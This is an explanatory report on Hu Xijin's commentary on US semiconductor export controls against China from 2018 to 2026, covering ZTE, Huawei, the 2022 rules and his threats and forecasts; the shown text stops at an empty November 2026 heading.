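# Hu Xijin on US semiconductor export controls against China, 2018–2026

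## Who is Hu Xijin, and which US chip controls did Hu comment on?

Hu Xijin, born in Beijing in 1960, is a Chinese journalist and commentator who edited the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under the Chinese Communist Party, from 2005 to 2021. He remains one of the most widely read political writers in China, and he regularly writes about US export controls on semiconductors. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. Since 2018 the US government has used them to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from Chinese companies. Hu has called this containment, urged China to respond by building up its own strength, and predicted that the restrictions would fail.

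Hu uses "containment" to mean a US policy of holding back China's development as a whole, beyond any specific security concern. In Chinese political writing, "hegemony" means dominance that a power keeps by coercing others. "Self-reliance" is the Chinese policy aim of making key technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut them off. "Decoupling" means separating the US and Chinese economies or technology supply chains. Hu has scoffed at the idea. When shoppers overwhelmed a new Costco in Shanghai in 2019, he wrote that American companies had "proved decoupling is a delusion".

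### The editor and the paper

Hu studied at an army college in Nanjing, earned a master's degree in Russian literature in 1989 and joined the People's Daily, the party's official newspaper. He later reported for the paper on the wars in Bosnia and Iraq. He took over the Global Times in 2005 and also ran its English edition, which started in 2009.

The People's Daily's publishing house owns the Global Times, but the tabloid has to sell copies. It made a profit of 24.5 million yuan in 2020 on revenue of 176 million, and its daily circulation exceeds two million. "Without ordinary people, our paper will die," Hu said. He said the paper had two bosses, the government and the market, and thought them equally important in the long run.

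The paper's two bosses can want different things, which makes it hard to read as a political signal. Hu has said that it publishes what party officials think in private but do not say in public. Critics see a business that makes money from nationalism, and specialists on Chinese politics generally treat the People's Daily as a better guide to the leadership's thinking. In 2016 China's internet regulator accused the tabloid of fabricating news, and the government reprimanded it for discussing the use of force against Taiwan.

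Hu stepped down in December 2021. Press reports linked his departure to Beijing's wish for firmer political guidance at the paper, at a time when the leadership wanted a less abrasive tone towards foreigners. He remained a prolific commentator after retiring. Global Voices (2024), an international network of bloggers and journalists, estimated that he usually posts about a dozen nationalistic comments a day across Weibo (China's main microblogging service), WeChat and X. His Weibo account has nearly 25 million followers.

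### How to read Hu's statements

Hu's commentary comes in several forms that do not all deserve the same weight. Most of it consists of Chinese-language Weibo posts for domestic readers. On X, he writes in English for foreigners. During the US–China trade war, some of his tweets reported what Beijing was about to do without naming a source, so outsiders could check them only by waiting to see what happened. Investors still paid attention. In a 2019 interview, Hu noted that his posts could move markets and promised to be "more cautious", according to Bloomberg's *Ex-China Editor Hu Banned on Social Media After Post on Economy* (2024). His signed columns and "Hu Says" commentaries for the Global Times, many of them videos, explain his reasoning at greater length and are the better source for his arguments.

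Many observers treat Hu as a bellwether. They believe he has close links to the party's inner circles, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese journalism. Critics call him "Frisbee Hu", likening him to a dog that fetches whatever the party throws. He still earns the name at times. In November 2026 the propaganda department of Zhejiang province dismissed talk of Chinese consumers cutting back, and Hu echoed some of its arguments in an article that accused the consumers of telling sob stories. *Translations About “Downgraded Consumption”* (China Digital Times, 2026) collects some of the angry replies.

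In July 2024, however, Hu misjudged what the party would tolerate. He noticed that the resolution from its recent Third Plenum, a meeting on long-term economic policy, left out an old phrase about public ownership as the mainstay of the economy. On 22 July he wrote on Weibo that private and state ownership had become "truly equal in their status" and called the change historic. Other users accused him of misleading the public, since China's constitution contains the missing phrase. The post disappeared, and soon afterwards the authorities suspended his accounts because of it, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg.

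Neither officials nor Hu explained the ban, though he did not deny it when a Hong Kong newspaper asked. Koetse, in *Hu Xijin’s Comeback to Weibo*, dates his Weibo silence from 27 July to 31 October 2024, just over three months. No major chip rule discussed below dates from that period, so the record on this subject is probably missing little. His X account was still silent when the China Media Project reported his return to Weibo in early November, although he was certainly using it again a year later. A lack of English posts on the December 2024 controls would therefore not show that Hu had nothing to say about them.

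Deleted posts are a bigger problem than the gap for anyone checking Hu's predictions. In June 2024 he attacked people who suspected a celebrated teenage contestant of cheating in a mathematics competition. After the organisers disqualified the contestant, Hu criticised the public excitement over the case. By then, Koetse notes, his earlier post was gone. Failed forecasts can disappear in the same way, so the surviving posts may make him look more accurate than he was.

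Hu is also sometimes more moderate than the prevailing mood. When nationalists called for a boycott of the drinks company Nongfu Spring over supposedly Japanese packaging, he defended private entrepreneurs, and he has been attacked as too liberal for such stands. In November 2025 he complained about growing censorship and said that state media had used harsh language about Japan that did not match the facts. Hu is a well-connected commentator, neither a spokesman nor an independent critic. His posts on chips show what he thought he could safely say and expected readers to like, but they are weak evidence of what the government had decided to do.

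For the same reason, this report attributes to Hu only words that he signed, posted under his own name or spoke, or that a source quotes directly from him. It attributes unsigned Global Times editorials to the paper, even those that appeared while he was editor and that he may well have approved. Articles the paper published after December 2021 are not his unless they carry his name. The paper's words and Hu's are easy to confuse because his column kept its prominent place on the newspaper's website after he retired.

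### The controls, 2018 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Steinfeld writes in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a 2025 law-journal article, that controls on chip technology for China barely existed a decade earlier but had come to cover almost all of the most advanced chip technology.

ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker in Shenzhen, was the first company to feel the full force of the controls. It had illegally shipped equipment to Iran and North Korea, and in March 2017 it agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. It then falsely told BIS that it had disciplined the staff responsible, when it had paid them full bonuses. In April 2018 BIS responded with a denial order, which barred ZTE from taking part in any transaction subject to US export rules and barred others from dealing with it in one, so ZTE could no longer buy American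 chips. The Commerce Department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) described the order as a regulatory action unrelated to trade policy. The department lifted the order that July, after ZTE had paid a further $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow and replaced its whole board (Commerce Department, 2018).

BIS next added Huawei, the larger Chinese telecoms company, and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List, effective 16 May 2019. Anyone selling American technology to the foreign organisations on this Commerce Department list needs a licence. The stated grounds for listing Huawei included alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran. China responded by announcing its own blacklist of foreign companies, the Unreliable Entity List.

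The listing left a large loophole because Huawei did not need to buy finished American chips. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed chips and sent the designs to foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) outside China.

A country can be good at designing chips and still depend on foreigners to make them. Designers need specialised software, which three firms based mainly in the United States dominate, and a foundry to manufacture the design. According to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, every advanced chip factory in the world depends critically on American technology, so the US government can block production of a Chinese design even at a factory in a third country.

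The legal instrument for doing so is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. In May 2020 BIS applied it to chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. Foundries could still deliver chips already in production if they shipped them within 120 days, and Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. In August the Commerce Department blocked those purchases too, by extending the rule to any foreign-made item that relied on US software or technology and was bound for a Huawei product. CSIS judged that the measures forced HiSilicon out of the market for several years.

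In December 2020 BIS put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List and said it would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. The industry labels manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. A 7-nanometre process is several years behind the most advanced. Steinfeld regards the SMIC restrictions as the most explicit statement up to that time that Chinese access to advanced chips was itself a security threat. ZTE and Huawei, by contrast, had faced accusations of breaking sanctions.

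The rules of 7 October 2022 went further and covered the whole country. The official reason, in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), was the military use of high-end chips. CSIS described four connected restrictions:

- Sellers needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to send China the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The threshold, as CSIS gave it, was 300 trillion operations per second together with a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second.
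- Foundries anywhere in the world could no longer make chips of that class for Chinese designers.
- Equipment makers could no longer freely supply Chinese factories with American machines for making processors at roughly 16 nanometres or below, or advanced memory chips.
- Suppliers needed licences to sell American components to Chinese firms that wanted to build such machines themselves.

The rules also barred Americans from supporting the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese plants. Steinfeld records that US equipment suppliers withdrew their workers from Chinese factories within days.

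A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the thresholds for both processing speed and connection speed, so a very fast processor with slower connections could still be exported without one. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, BIS extended the controls on 17 October 2023 to less capable chips, more kinds of manufacturing equipment and more countries.

The next large package, on 2 December 2024, dealt mainly with manufacturing. BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that the aim was to "further impair" China's capability to produce advanced chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2024) listed new or revised controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool. BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need alongside the processor, and added more than 140 organisations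 to the Entity List. Steinfeld adds that any American content was now enough to bring a wide range of foreign-built chipmaking machines under US rules.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The US government later let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H20 and H200 models to China.

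The latest tightening covers chips that stay outside China. Earlier controls mostly restricted where the chips themselves could go, so a Chinese company could rent compute (the processing power for training and running AI models) from a data centre in another country. BIS (2026) described its November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies using such arrangements to get round the existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

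Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a modest cluster for a company that trains large models. BIS also imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it saw a risk of diversion, but exempted American-owned customers. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from then to obtain a licence, and BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

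## What did Hu say about ZTE and Huawei, and did the promised retaliation come?

### ZTE, April 2018

When the US Commerce Department cut ZTE off from its American suppliers in April 2018, Hu immediately sided with the company. "Tonight Old Hu and Global Times staff are all ZTE people!" he wrote on Weibo, according to the Chinese technology news site TechNode. More than ten thousand users liked the post. Weibo showed that he had posted it from an iPhone 7, and by the next day a post calling him a hypocrite for this was even more popular.

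On 17 April, Hu attributed the ban to an "afraid and desperate" United States that wanted to derail China's progress in 5G, then the next generation of mobile networks. He argued that the more Washington oppressed ZTE, the harder the company should work, and that it "must not fall". He asked Chinese society to support ZTE and Huawei.

The official American reason for the ban was that ZTE had breached its 2017 sanctions settlement, which had nothing to do with 5G. TechNode reported that the company was supposed to dismiss four top executives and withhold bonuses from 35 other people, and that in March 2018 it admitted paying the bonuses. The US investigation dated back to 2012, years before Donald Trump's tariffs. Caixin's *U.S. ‘Stifling’ Chinese Tech, State Media Says After ZTE Ban* pointed out that Chinese media accused Washington of opportunism without denying its grounds. In the remarks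 that TechNode quoted, Hu did not deny them either, and went straight from the punishment to Washington's motive.

A government can have a sound legal case and still pursue it for strategic reasons, so ZTE's breach does not refute Hu. The way the ban ended is harder to reconcile with his account. In early May ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. On 13 May Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get the company "back into business, fast", because China was losing too many jobs. US law enforcement and intelligence officials had advised against this, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). A president determined to cripple Chinese 5G would hardly have tried to rescue ZTE four weeks into the ban. But Trump's intervention also undermined the Commerce Department's claim that the order was unrelated to trade policy, and it gave Chinese readers some reason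 to think the penalty was political, since the two presidents could bargain over it.

Besides the $1.4 billion and the new board, the Commerce Department's settlement required ZTE to replace its senior leadership and keep a compliance team for ten years to monitor its exports in real time. The team is selected by BIS and answers to it. BIS also suspended a new denial order for the same ten years and can activate it if ZTE commits further violations.

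ZTE survived the 88-day ban by accepting American supervision, which is not what Hu had urged. Caixin's *The Wake-Up Call for China’s Chip Industry* recounts that Zhang Zhenhui, one of the executives who lost their jobs, called his departure "truly unwilling and deeply humiliating" in a farewell letter.

That week, the Global Times argued in an unsigned commentary that China should make its own chips. It called the ban a wake-up call, noted that China was importing $200 billion worth of chips a year and proposed spending that money on a domestic industry. The newspaper also warned that the US "may use this tool more widely in future", which it soon did with measures against Huawei and SMIC. Hu can be credited with the argument and the warning only as the paper's editor.

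The paper was asking for a lot. Caixin reported that imports supplied as much as 95% of the high-end processors, programmable chips and chip-design software China used. SMIC had just mastered the 28-nanometre process, while Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC were already working on 7 nanometres.

### Meng Wanzhou and the stick behind the ministry

In December 2018 Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, at the request of the United States, which suspected violations of its sanctions on Iran. The Jakarta Post (2018) carried a news-agency report on the Chinese reaction, which quoted a Global Times editorial, rather than Hu himself, calling Washington's efforts to contain China's high-tech ambitions a "despicable rogue's approach".

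Hu himself responded with another Weibo post supporting Huawei, again sent from his iPhone, and users again told him to change phones. He opened a speech at the paper's annual conference on 8 December with the episode. The published text, *我为什么用苹果手机发帖挺华为* ("Why I use an Apple phone to post in support of Huawei") (Hu, 2018), is his most revealing statement on the subject in these years.

Hu said he had been tempted to switch to a ZTE or Huawei phone in April, but by December he thought switching would send the wrong message. He argued that China sells more to the world than it buys, so it should treat foreign goods fairly in its own market. He also said that Apple had done nothing to provoke China, and that his phone had probably come from a Chinese factory and combined the interests of both countries.

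Hu then explained the Global Times editorials from the start of the trade war, which had called for the courage of the Korean War and for knocking out one of Trump's front teeth. He had hoped the Americans would see such language as a stick behind China's commerce ministry. Unfortunately, he told the audience, "we did not scare Trump". He added that the Americans had not scared China either, since Beijing had answered all of their tariffs.

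Here Hu, the paper's editor, openly described its toughest language as an attempt at deterrence and said that it had failed. He was talking about editorials on tariffs, so the admission does not necessarily apply to his later tweets about Huawei. But it is a reason to ask whether Hu was reporting a decision in each tweet or attempting deterrence again.

In the speech, Hu also said that by the second half of 2018 he worried less about economic losses from a long fight than about outside pressure making China more conservative. He called it one of China's core interests to ease relations with the West and keep those with the US from turning into a cold war. So even as he promised retaliation over the following year, he had reasons to want it limited.

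### The warnings of 2019

The US put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and Hu tweeted on 17 May that "China will certainly retaliate for barbaric suppression Huawei received". FXStreet's *China will certainly retaliate for barbaric suppression Huawei received* gives the rest of the tweet, which is more cautious. Hu believed that Beijing was still choosing its targets and methods, and that it wanted to minimise the damage to itself and to confidence in China's opening up. He named no company or date.

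Hu sounded better informed two weeks later, when he tweeted on 31 May that, "based on what I know," China would take "major retaliative measures" over the listing of Huawei and other companies, and that more would follow. He did not explain how he knew. Bloomberg's *China Plans 'Major Retaliative Measures' on U.S. for Huawei* (2019) reported at the same time, citing people familiar with the matter, that Beijing had prepared a plan to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons, if needed.

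China's commerce ministry announced the Unreliable Entity List that same day. Bloomberg's story on the tweet does not mention the list, which suggests that Hu tweeted before the announcement, if only by hours. The tweet therefore counts as advance notice of a policy. According to Lawfare, a site on national-security law, companies on the list would face restrictions on sales, investment and business licences, and individuals could lose the right to travel to China or work there. But the list had no names on it, so it is unclear whether the policy was "major".

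The delivery firm FedEx was the first American company to face consequences. Huawei accused it of diverting two parcels to the United States that were meant for addresses in China, and of rerouting two others. FedEx apologised. On 1 June the state news agency Xinhua announced an investigation into whether the firm had harmed the "legitimate rights and interests" of Chinese clients. The timing makes the investigation look like part of the response to the Huawei listing, but the stated reason was the handling of parcels, and FedEx was not among the first companies Beijing placed on the new list.

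In June Hu gave a third warning, this time about Chinese exports. He tweeted that China was "building a management mechanism to protect China's key technologies", and that some technology exports to the United States would come under its control. He called this both an improvement to China's own system and a response to the American crackdown. The Business Standard's *China to curb some technology exports to U.S* notes that around the same time Xinhua reported a plan by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, to study a list system for managing technological security. Hu may have been ahead of Xinhua or merely repeating its news in English, but the work he described was under way.

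That work eventually led to the Export Control Law, which China's legislature passed in October 2020 and which took effect on 1 December. It allows Beijing to require licences for sensitive goods and technology, and to take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm China. The commerce ministry had published a first draft in 2017, before Trump's chip measures against ZTE and Huawei, so the law was not simply a response to them. Hu's description of a mechanism with two purposes holds up well, and is the most accurate and least dramatic of his warnings from this period.

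In December 2019, the business arm of the Global Times tweeted that China would soon publish its blacklist and that American companies would be on it, as Walsh (2019) reported in *China Speeding Up Release of ‘Unreliable Entity List’*. The tweet, which was not Hu's, cited an unnamed source and gave a new reason for the list. It said Beijing was hurrying because of a US bill on human rights abuses in China's western Xinjiang region. China still had not published the list by the end of that winter.

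### Qualcomm, Cisco, Apple and Boeing

On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department moved to stop foreign foundries from using American technology to make chips designed by Huawei. Hu responded on Twitter with his most specific threat. "Based on what I know", he wrote, if the US further blocked the supply of key technology to Huawei, China would activate the Unreliable Entity List, restrict or investigate American companies such as Qualcomm, Cisco and Apple, and suspend purchases of Boeing aircraft.

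The Global Times published the same threats, citing a source close to the government. CGTN's *China to put U.S. firms including Apple, Boeing on unreliable list* (2020) repeated them for the state broadcaster's international audience. This coverage suggests that Beijing at least did not mind Washington hearing the threats, but no ministry had made them in its own name. For that reason, The China Project's *Will Beijing take revenge on Qualcomm, Cisco, Apple, and Boeing?* (2020) found it hard to tell whether they were credible. It also noted that the same blacklist had come to nothing a year earlier.

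Hu's choice of companies in the tweet contrasts with his 2018 speech. Seventeen months earlier, he had told an audience that Apple had done nothing to provoke China and that his iPhone represented a shared interest. Apple had not turned against China since then. It served as leverage in the tweet because it mattered to Americans and depended on China.

This tweet is also the closest Hu is known to have come to commenting on Huawei's loss of TSMC, the foundry it relied on for its advanced chips. SinoInsider's *Sino-US ‘cold war’ heats up on the tech front* (2020) treats the tweet as an apparent response to the new rule and quotes a US official, Keith Krach, as saying there was "no assurance whatsoever" that TSMC would get a licence to supply Huawei. Hu was therefore reacting to the prospect of the cut-off. TSMC made its last shipment four months later, on 15 September, and he is not known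 to have commented on the cut-off when it happened.

It was a heavy blow to Huawei. Caixin (2020) reported that the company had been TSMC's second-largest customer. Samsung and SK hynix, the two big South Korean memory-chip makers, were also reportedly ending supplies that day. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought Huawei's survival was at risk. In an interview in *‘A real uphill battle’* (Chan, 2020), he cited an estimate that its smartphone output would fall from a peak of more than 250 million a year to 50 million in 2021. Huawei survived and later recovered.

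Because Hu's threat was conditional, China's failure to punish Apple or Boeing would have proved nothing if Washington had backed down. But Washington tightened the rule again in August, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September. The threat had failed to deter Washington, and Hu's condition for the retaliation he had clearly described was met on any reading.

Over the weekend after TSMC's last shipment, the commerce ministry released more detailed rules for the Unreliable Entity List, again without naming a company. Fortune (2020) noted that Chinese state media were now mentioning the London-based bank HSBC as a possible target. Hu was right that China would activate the list, if issuing rules counts as activating it. The action he had promised against the four companies in retaliation for the cut-off did not come that autumn.

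Hu may still have been telling the truth about what he had heard. Officials can prepare a plan, allow a well-connected editor to mention it, and then shelve it. In that case, Hu would have been right that Beijing had the option but wrong to say that China "will" use it. The difference mattered to Boeing investors, but readers could not tell from the opening words, "Based on what I know", which kind of statement they were reading. Hu had also used those words in May 2019, when an announcement followed the same day.

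### Why Beijing held back

In September 2020, Triolo said Chinese leaders were responding cautiously because they were trying to "run the clock out", hoping that Joe Biden would win the presidential election in November and reconsider some of the restrictions. At home, they were putting money into the chip industry through a national investment fund and making it easier for semiconductor companies to raise money on the Shanghai stock market.

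China's dependence on foreign technology gave Beijing another reason for restraint. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, identified manufacturing equipment and chip-design software as areas in which China was very weak, and the Huawei sanctions had exposed its dependence on both. Fuller also argued that the wider the American sanctions became, the more willing local and foreign firms would be to help China get around that dependence. Attacking prominent foreign companies would probably have made their help harder to win. Hu had partly predicted this restraint in his first Huawei tweet, when he wrote that Beijing would try to minimise the damage to China, and that caveat described what happened in 2020 better than his threat of retaliation did.

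By late September the Global Times was preparing its readers for a long effort. Global Times' *China needs new long tech march after US attack on SMIC* (2020), an unsigned editorial published after news of US restrictions on SMIC, described the move as a new battleground after the "all-out siege" of Huawei. The headline alludes to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat of 1934–35, which the party remembers as the hardship that came before victory. The editorial, again in the paper's words rather than Hu's, repeated the paper's argument from the ZTE affair with a longer timetable.

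### The first names on the list

China added the first companies to its Unreliable Entity List, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense (a unit of Raytheon Technologies), on 16 February 2023. This was more than three and a half years after it announced the list and more than a year after Hu had left the Global Times. Fortune (2023) reported that China's stated reason was the companies' weapons sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, rather than anything related to chips or Huawei.

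The penalties barred the two companies from trading with China or making new investments there, banned their senior managers from entering the country, and imposed fines of twice the value of their Taiwan arms contracts, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Another firm, Davis Polk, expected little practical effect. American law already stopped both companies from selling defence goods to China, and both had been under earlier Chinese sanctions or export controls. Beijing had chosen targets it could punish with almost no harm to itself, which would not have been true of Apple, with its Chinese factories.

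A day later the commerce ministry tried to reassure other foreign companies. It said use of the list was "strictly limited" and aimed at "very few foreign entities breaking the law", according to Caixin's *China Vows ‘Limited’ Use of Sanctions List for Foreign Firms* (2023). In 2020 Hu had presented the list as a weapon against some of America's best-known companies, the kind the ministry was now reassuring.

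Some of the firms Hu named in his May 2020 tweet did eventually run into trouble. In May 2024 China added Boeing's defence business to the list, again over arms sales to Taiwan. In April 2025 Chinese airlines temporarily stopped accepting Boeing aircraft during a new round of tariffs, and that October China's market regulator opened an investigation into Qualcomm over its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli chip designer. But Hu had said China would act if the US cut off Huawei's technology, and these measures came four or five years later, in disputes over Taiwan, tariffs and a company takeover. They show that Beijing could apply the kind of pressure he described, but they don't support his forecast that it would do so for Huawei.

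## How did Hu explain the October 2022 rules and those that followed?

Hu had left his job as editor ten months before the Biden administration issued the October 2022 rules. His response to them was much calmer than his tweets about Huawei. *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, a round-up of Chinese reactions published later that month by the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates two passages from his response. In them, Hu neither threatens American companies nor claims to know Beijing's plans.

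### Fear of being overtaken

Hu wrote that the US was trying to contain China because it most feared China's steady development, which might take China past the US in total GDP within ten years. He said its measures had caused some trouble but not the "material restraints" on China's development that Washington was hoping for. He added that they mattered less as China got used to them, and that the US was "running out of moves". He thought China could simply carry on, and that the best answers to containment were to outgrow the US economy over the long term and to keep strengthening Chinese science and technology.

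As evidence of the fear, Hu cited an American statement that the next ten years were critical. He probably meant the 2022 US National Security Strategy, which called the coming decade "decisive" for competition with China. That phrase doesn't specify what Washington fears, so the part about GDP is Hu's inference. Others in China drew a similar inference. In Chen Zishuai's *三位国际问题专家接受环球时报专访* ("Three international affairs experts speak to the Global Times"), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University put the size of China's economy first among the things to watch over the next five to ten years. But Wu also listed Taiwan and breakthroughs in the technologies that the US can cut off, while Hu gave only the economic motive.

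ChinaTalk placed the translated passages among reactions to the new rules, but they do not mention chips. Hu was writing about American policy towards China as a whole, which makes his claim about "material restraints" weaker than it first looks. A country can lose access to the best AI chips and still have a growing economy, so Hu could be right about China's development and still tell readers almost nothing about its chip industry.

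The timing also encouraged calm. The Communist Party's national congress opened on 16 October, and ChinaTalk observed that nobody in China had an interest in highlighting a setback that week. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* adds that China's reaction looked muted because the country had already been responding before the rules arrived. That somewhat supports Hu's advice to carry on.

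### Hegemony or military security?

The breadth of the rules is the best evidence for Hu's view of American motives. The US had traditionally tried to stay two generations ahead of China in chip technology. CSIS concluded that the Biden administration now wanted to push China below the level it had already reached, and described this as "strangling with an intent to kill". The rules threatened SMIC's existing 14-nanometre production line and the most advanced plants of YMTC, a memory-chip maker that Apple had been considering as a supplier for iPhones sold in China. The restrictions on AI chips applied to every buyer in China, even an American company running a data centre there.

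The American reply is that nobody can reliably separate civilian buyers in China from military ones. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government tries to give its armed forces access to the best commercial technology. Washington had tried a narrower ban in 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, the university kept building leading supercomputers with the banned processors, which shell companies bought for it. *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022) reports that the Chinese military obtained AI chips in the same way. The problem persisted under the broader rules. DW, citing Reuters, reported that tender documents from 2025 and early 2026 show Chinese universities, some with military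 links, buying restricted servers.

Chinese officials reject this justification, though they are less specific than Hu about the real motive. In October 2022 the foreign ministry accused the US of stretching the concept of national security to hold back Chinese companies. In 2026 it made the same complaint about the rule on overseas data centres and also accused the US of "economic coercion", according to Phoenix's *美升级芯片出口管制* (2026) ("US steps up chip export controls"). The ministry did not mention a race for GDP on either occasion.

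Hu's GDP explanation fits the details of the rules poorly. The 2022 threshold included a test for connection speed, so it left out powerful processors for single machines, such as games consoles. A government trying to slow the whole Chinese economy would have had better targets, such as the ordinary chips in cars and factory equipment. CSIS also judged that Washington was not trying to push China into a recession.

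Military concerns do not easily explain the restrictions on phone memory, and they explain later policy even less well. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, but if those chips help China design weapons, giving the US government a share of the revenue does not make them less dangerous.

Both explanations contain some truth, because the same technologies have military and economic uses. Steinfeld says the broad aim of the controls was to slow Chinese work on AI, quantum computing and other technology relevant to advanced weapons. Hu was right that the US wanted to hold China back in advanced computing, even if its reasons were military. He had much less evidence that it did so out of fear of a larger Chinese economy.

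### If the controls hardly matter, why is self-reliance urgent?

Hu said the American measures were no great problem, but also that stronger Chinese science was one of the best answers to them. If the measures are no great problem, it is not obvious why China needs to spend so much on making its own chips.

One way to reconcile the two is to separate the short term from the long term. Sheehan explains that before October 2022, the best Chinese designers could have their chips made in Taiwan, and Chinese factories bought foreign machines whenever they could, so Chinese suppliers had few demanding customers to learn from. American sales gave China better technology but kept it dependent. A ban forces Chinese firms to work with each other, which hurts at first and may help later. Sheehan describes the rules as a bet that also cutting off machine components and American expertise would outweigh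 that benefit. He expected a "truly devastating" effect on China's access to advanced chips for one to three years and a deep one for several years after that, but thought the longer-term outcome very uncertain.

Hu described the recovery but left out the early damage, which people closer to the industry acknowledged. Semiconductor Bellwether, a popular WeChat account about chips, advised blacklisted manufacturers to go back to older 90- and 55-nanometre products made with Chinese machines, since making 7-nanometre chips with American tools was no longer realistic. "We cannot return to the old ways," it warned. Both wanted self-reliance, but Hu advised China to keep doing what it was already doing, while the WeChat account thought self-reliance meant changing direction and taking a step backwards.

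Wu Zihao, a former TSMC employee, was gloomier. *Elite China Reacts to Export Controls* (Zhang and Welch, 2023) translates an article in which he estimated that an all-Chinese production line would reach 28 nanometres in 2030 if everything went perfectly. Chinese factories using foreign equipment could already make 14-nanometre and even 7-nanometre chips. Wu blamed "ignorant wolf-warrior thinking", meaning aggressive nationalist talk, for hiding how weak the industry was. He was criticising a general mood, not Hu in particular. The article disappeared from WeChat within a day. Optimistic posts like Hu's did not run that risk, so their number is a poor guide to what informed people in China believed.

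Some ordinary readers were sceptical too. When the economist Larry Lang argued that China's share of the world market would defeat the controls, a reader asked in one of the most popular replies whether a market can produce technology. The same question applies to Hu's faith in growth. A larger economy can pay for more research, but money alone does not produce lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

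Others had more practical suggestions. Caixin's 2022 editorial *How China Should Respond to 'Decoupling'* called for China to open up further. Gu Wenjun, a chip analyst whom Zhang and Welch also translate, wanted China to retaliate selectively and keep working with Japanese and Dutch suppliers, even if they could no longer sell it their best machines. *技术权力视角下美国对华技术竞争及中国应对* ("US technology competition with China and China's response, from the perspective of technological power") recommended improving relations with America's allies and investing to clear bottlenecks in Chinese research. In 2018 Hu had called easing relations with the West a core Chinese interest, but he doesn't mention it in the translated passages from 2022.

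His old newspaper also sounded more worried than he did. Global Times' *Facing the ‘Dark Skies and Mountainous Terrain’ of American Technological Hegemony* (2022), published on 28 October, accused Washington of seeking "microchip hegemony" and of trying to weaken or even eliminate China's high-end chip industry. An attempt to eliminate a whole industry is much more serious than the familiar American routine Hu described to his followers. The article, which Hu did not write, predicted as confidently as he did that the attempt would fail, on the grounds that China's specialists were already world-class.

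### August 2026: a failed strategy

By August 2026 Hu had moved from saying the controls did little harm to saying they had failed. On 5 August Beijing announced five countermeasures against recent US restrictions, including sanctions on American organisations that had helped Washington penalise Chinese companies and limits on exports to the US of goods used to make drones. The next day Hu wrote that the American strategy of using chips to seal China off had failed. He argued that Washington had turned to restricting Chinese drones, humanoid robots and power inverters because Chinese technology was advancing in so many fields.

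In the same post he conceded that the US still held on to high-end chips, though he thought it had few other levers that were easy to use. This contradicts his claim that the controls had failed if Washington's aim was to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands, since by his own account it was still doing so. His claim is more arguable if the aim was to stop China building competitive AI, and he cited the rapid progress of Chinese models.

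A year earlier, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had also played down the effect of the controls, but he was more open about the gap with American chips. He suggested that Huawei's chips were a generation behind and that the US was exaggerating the company's achievements (Fortune, 2025).

Hu's standard of success had changed since 2022. In the August post he judged the contest by AI and by what each side could withhold from the other, and did not mention GDP. He was also no longer content for China to carry on quietly. He wrote that China makes about 70% of the world's optical modules, which carry data between machines in a data centre, and that every American technological advantage, including chips, ultimately depends on rare earths. He also wrote that China had forced the Trump administration to compromise in 2025 by cutting off rare earths.

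Hu had returned to deterrence, with better leverage than the threat against Apple in 2020 because American buyers had few other suppliers for the goods he was now discussing. He predicted that the US would probably not escalate on a large scale, and that the two countries would keep fighting without a complete break.

Hu's claim that America was short of options had hardly changed: in 2022 he said it was running out of moves, and in 2026 that its tools were getting weaker. Yet the August post lists several new American restrictions, which Hu dismissed as hasty improvisation. This makes his claim very hard to disprove, because he can treat inaction as evidence that Washington has run out of moves and new restrictions as evidence of panic. Hu posts so often that two comments almost four years apart cannot show when his emphasis changed.

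### November 2026: Nvidia and the two kinds of containment

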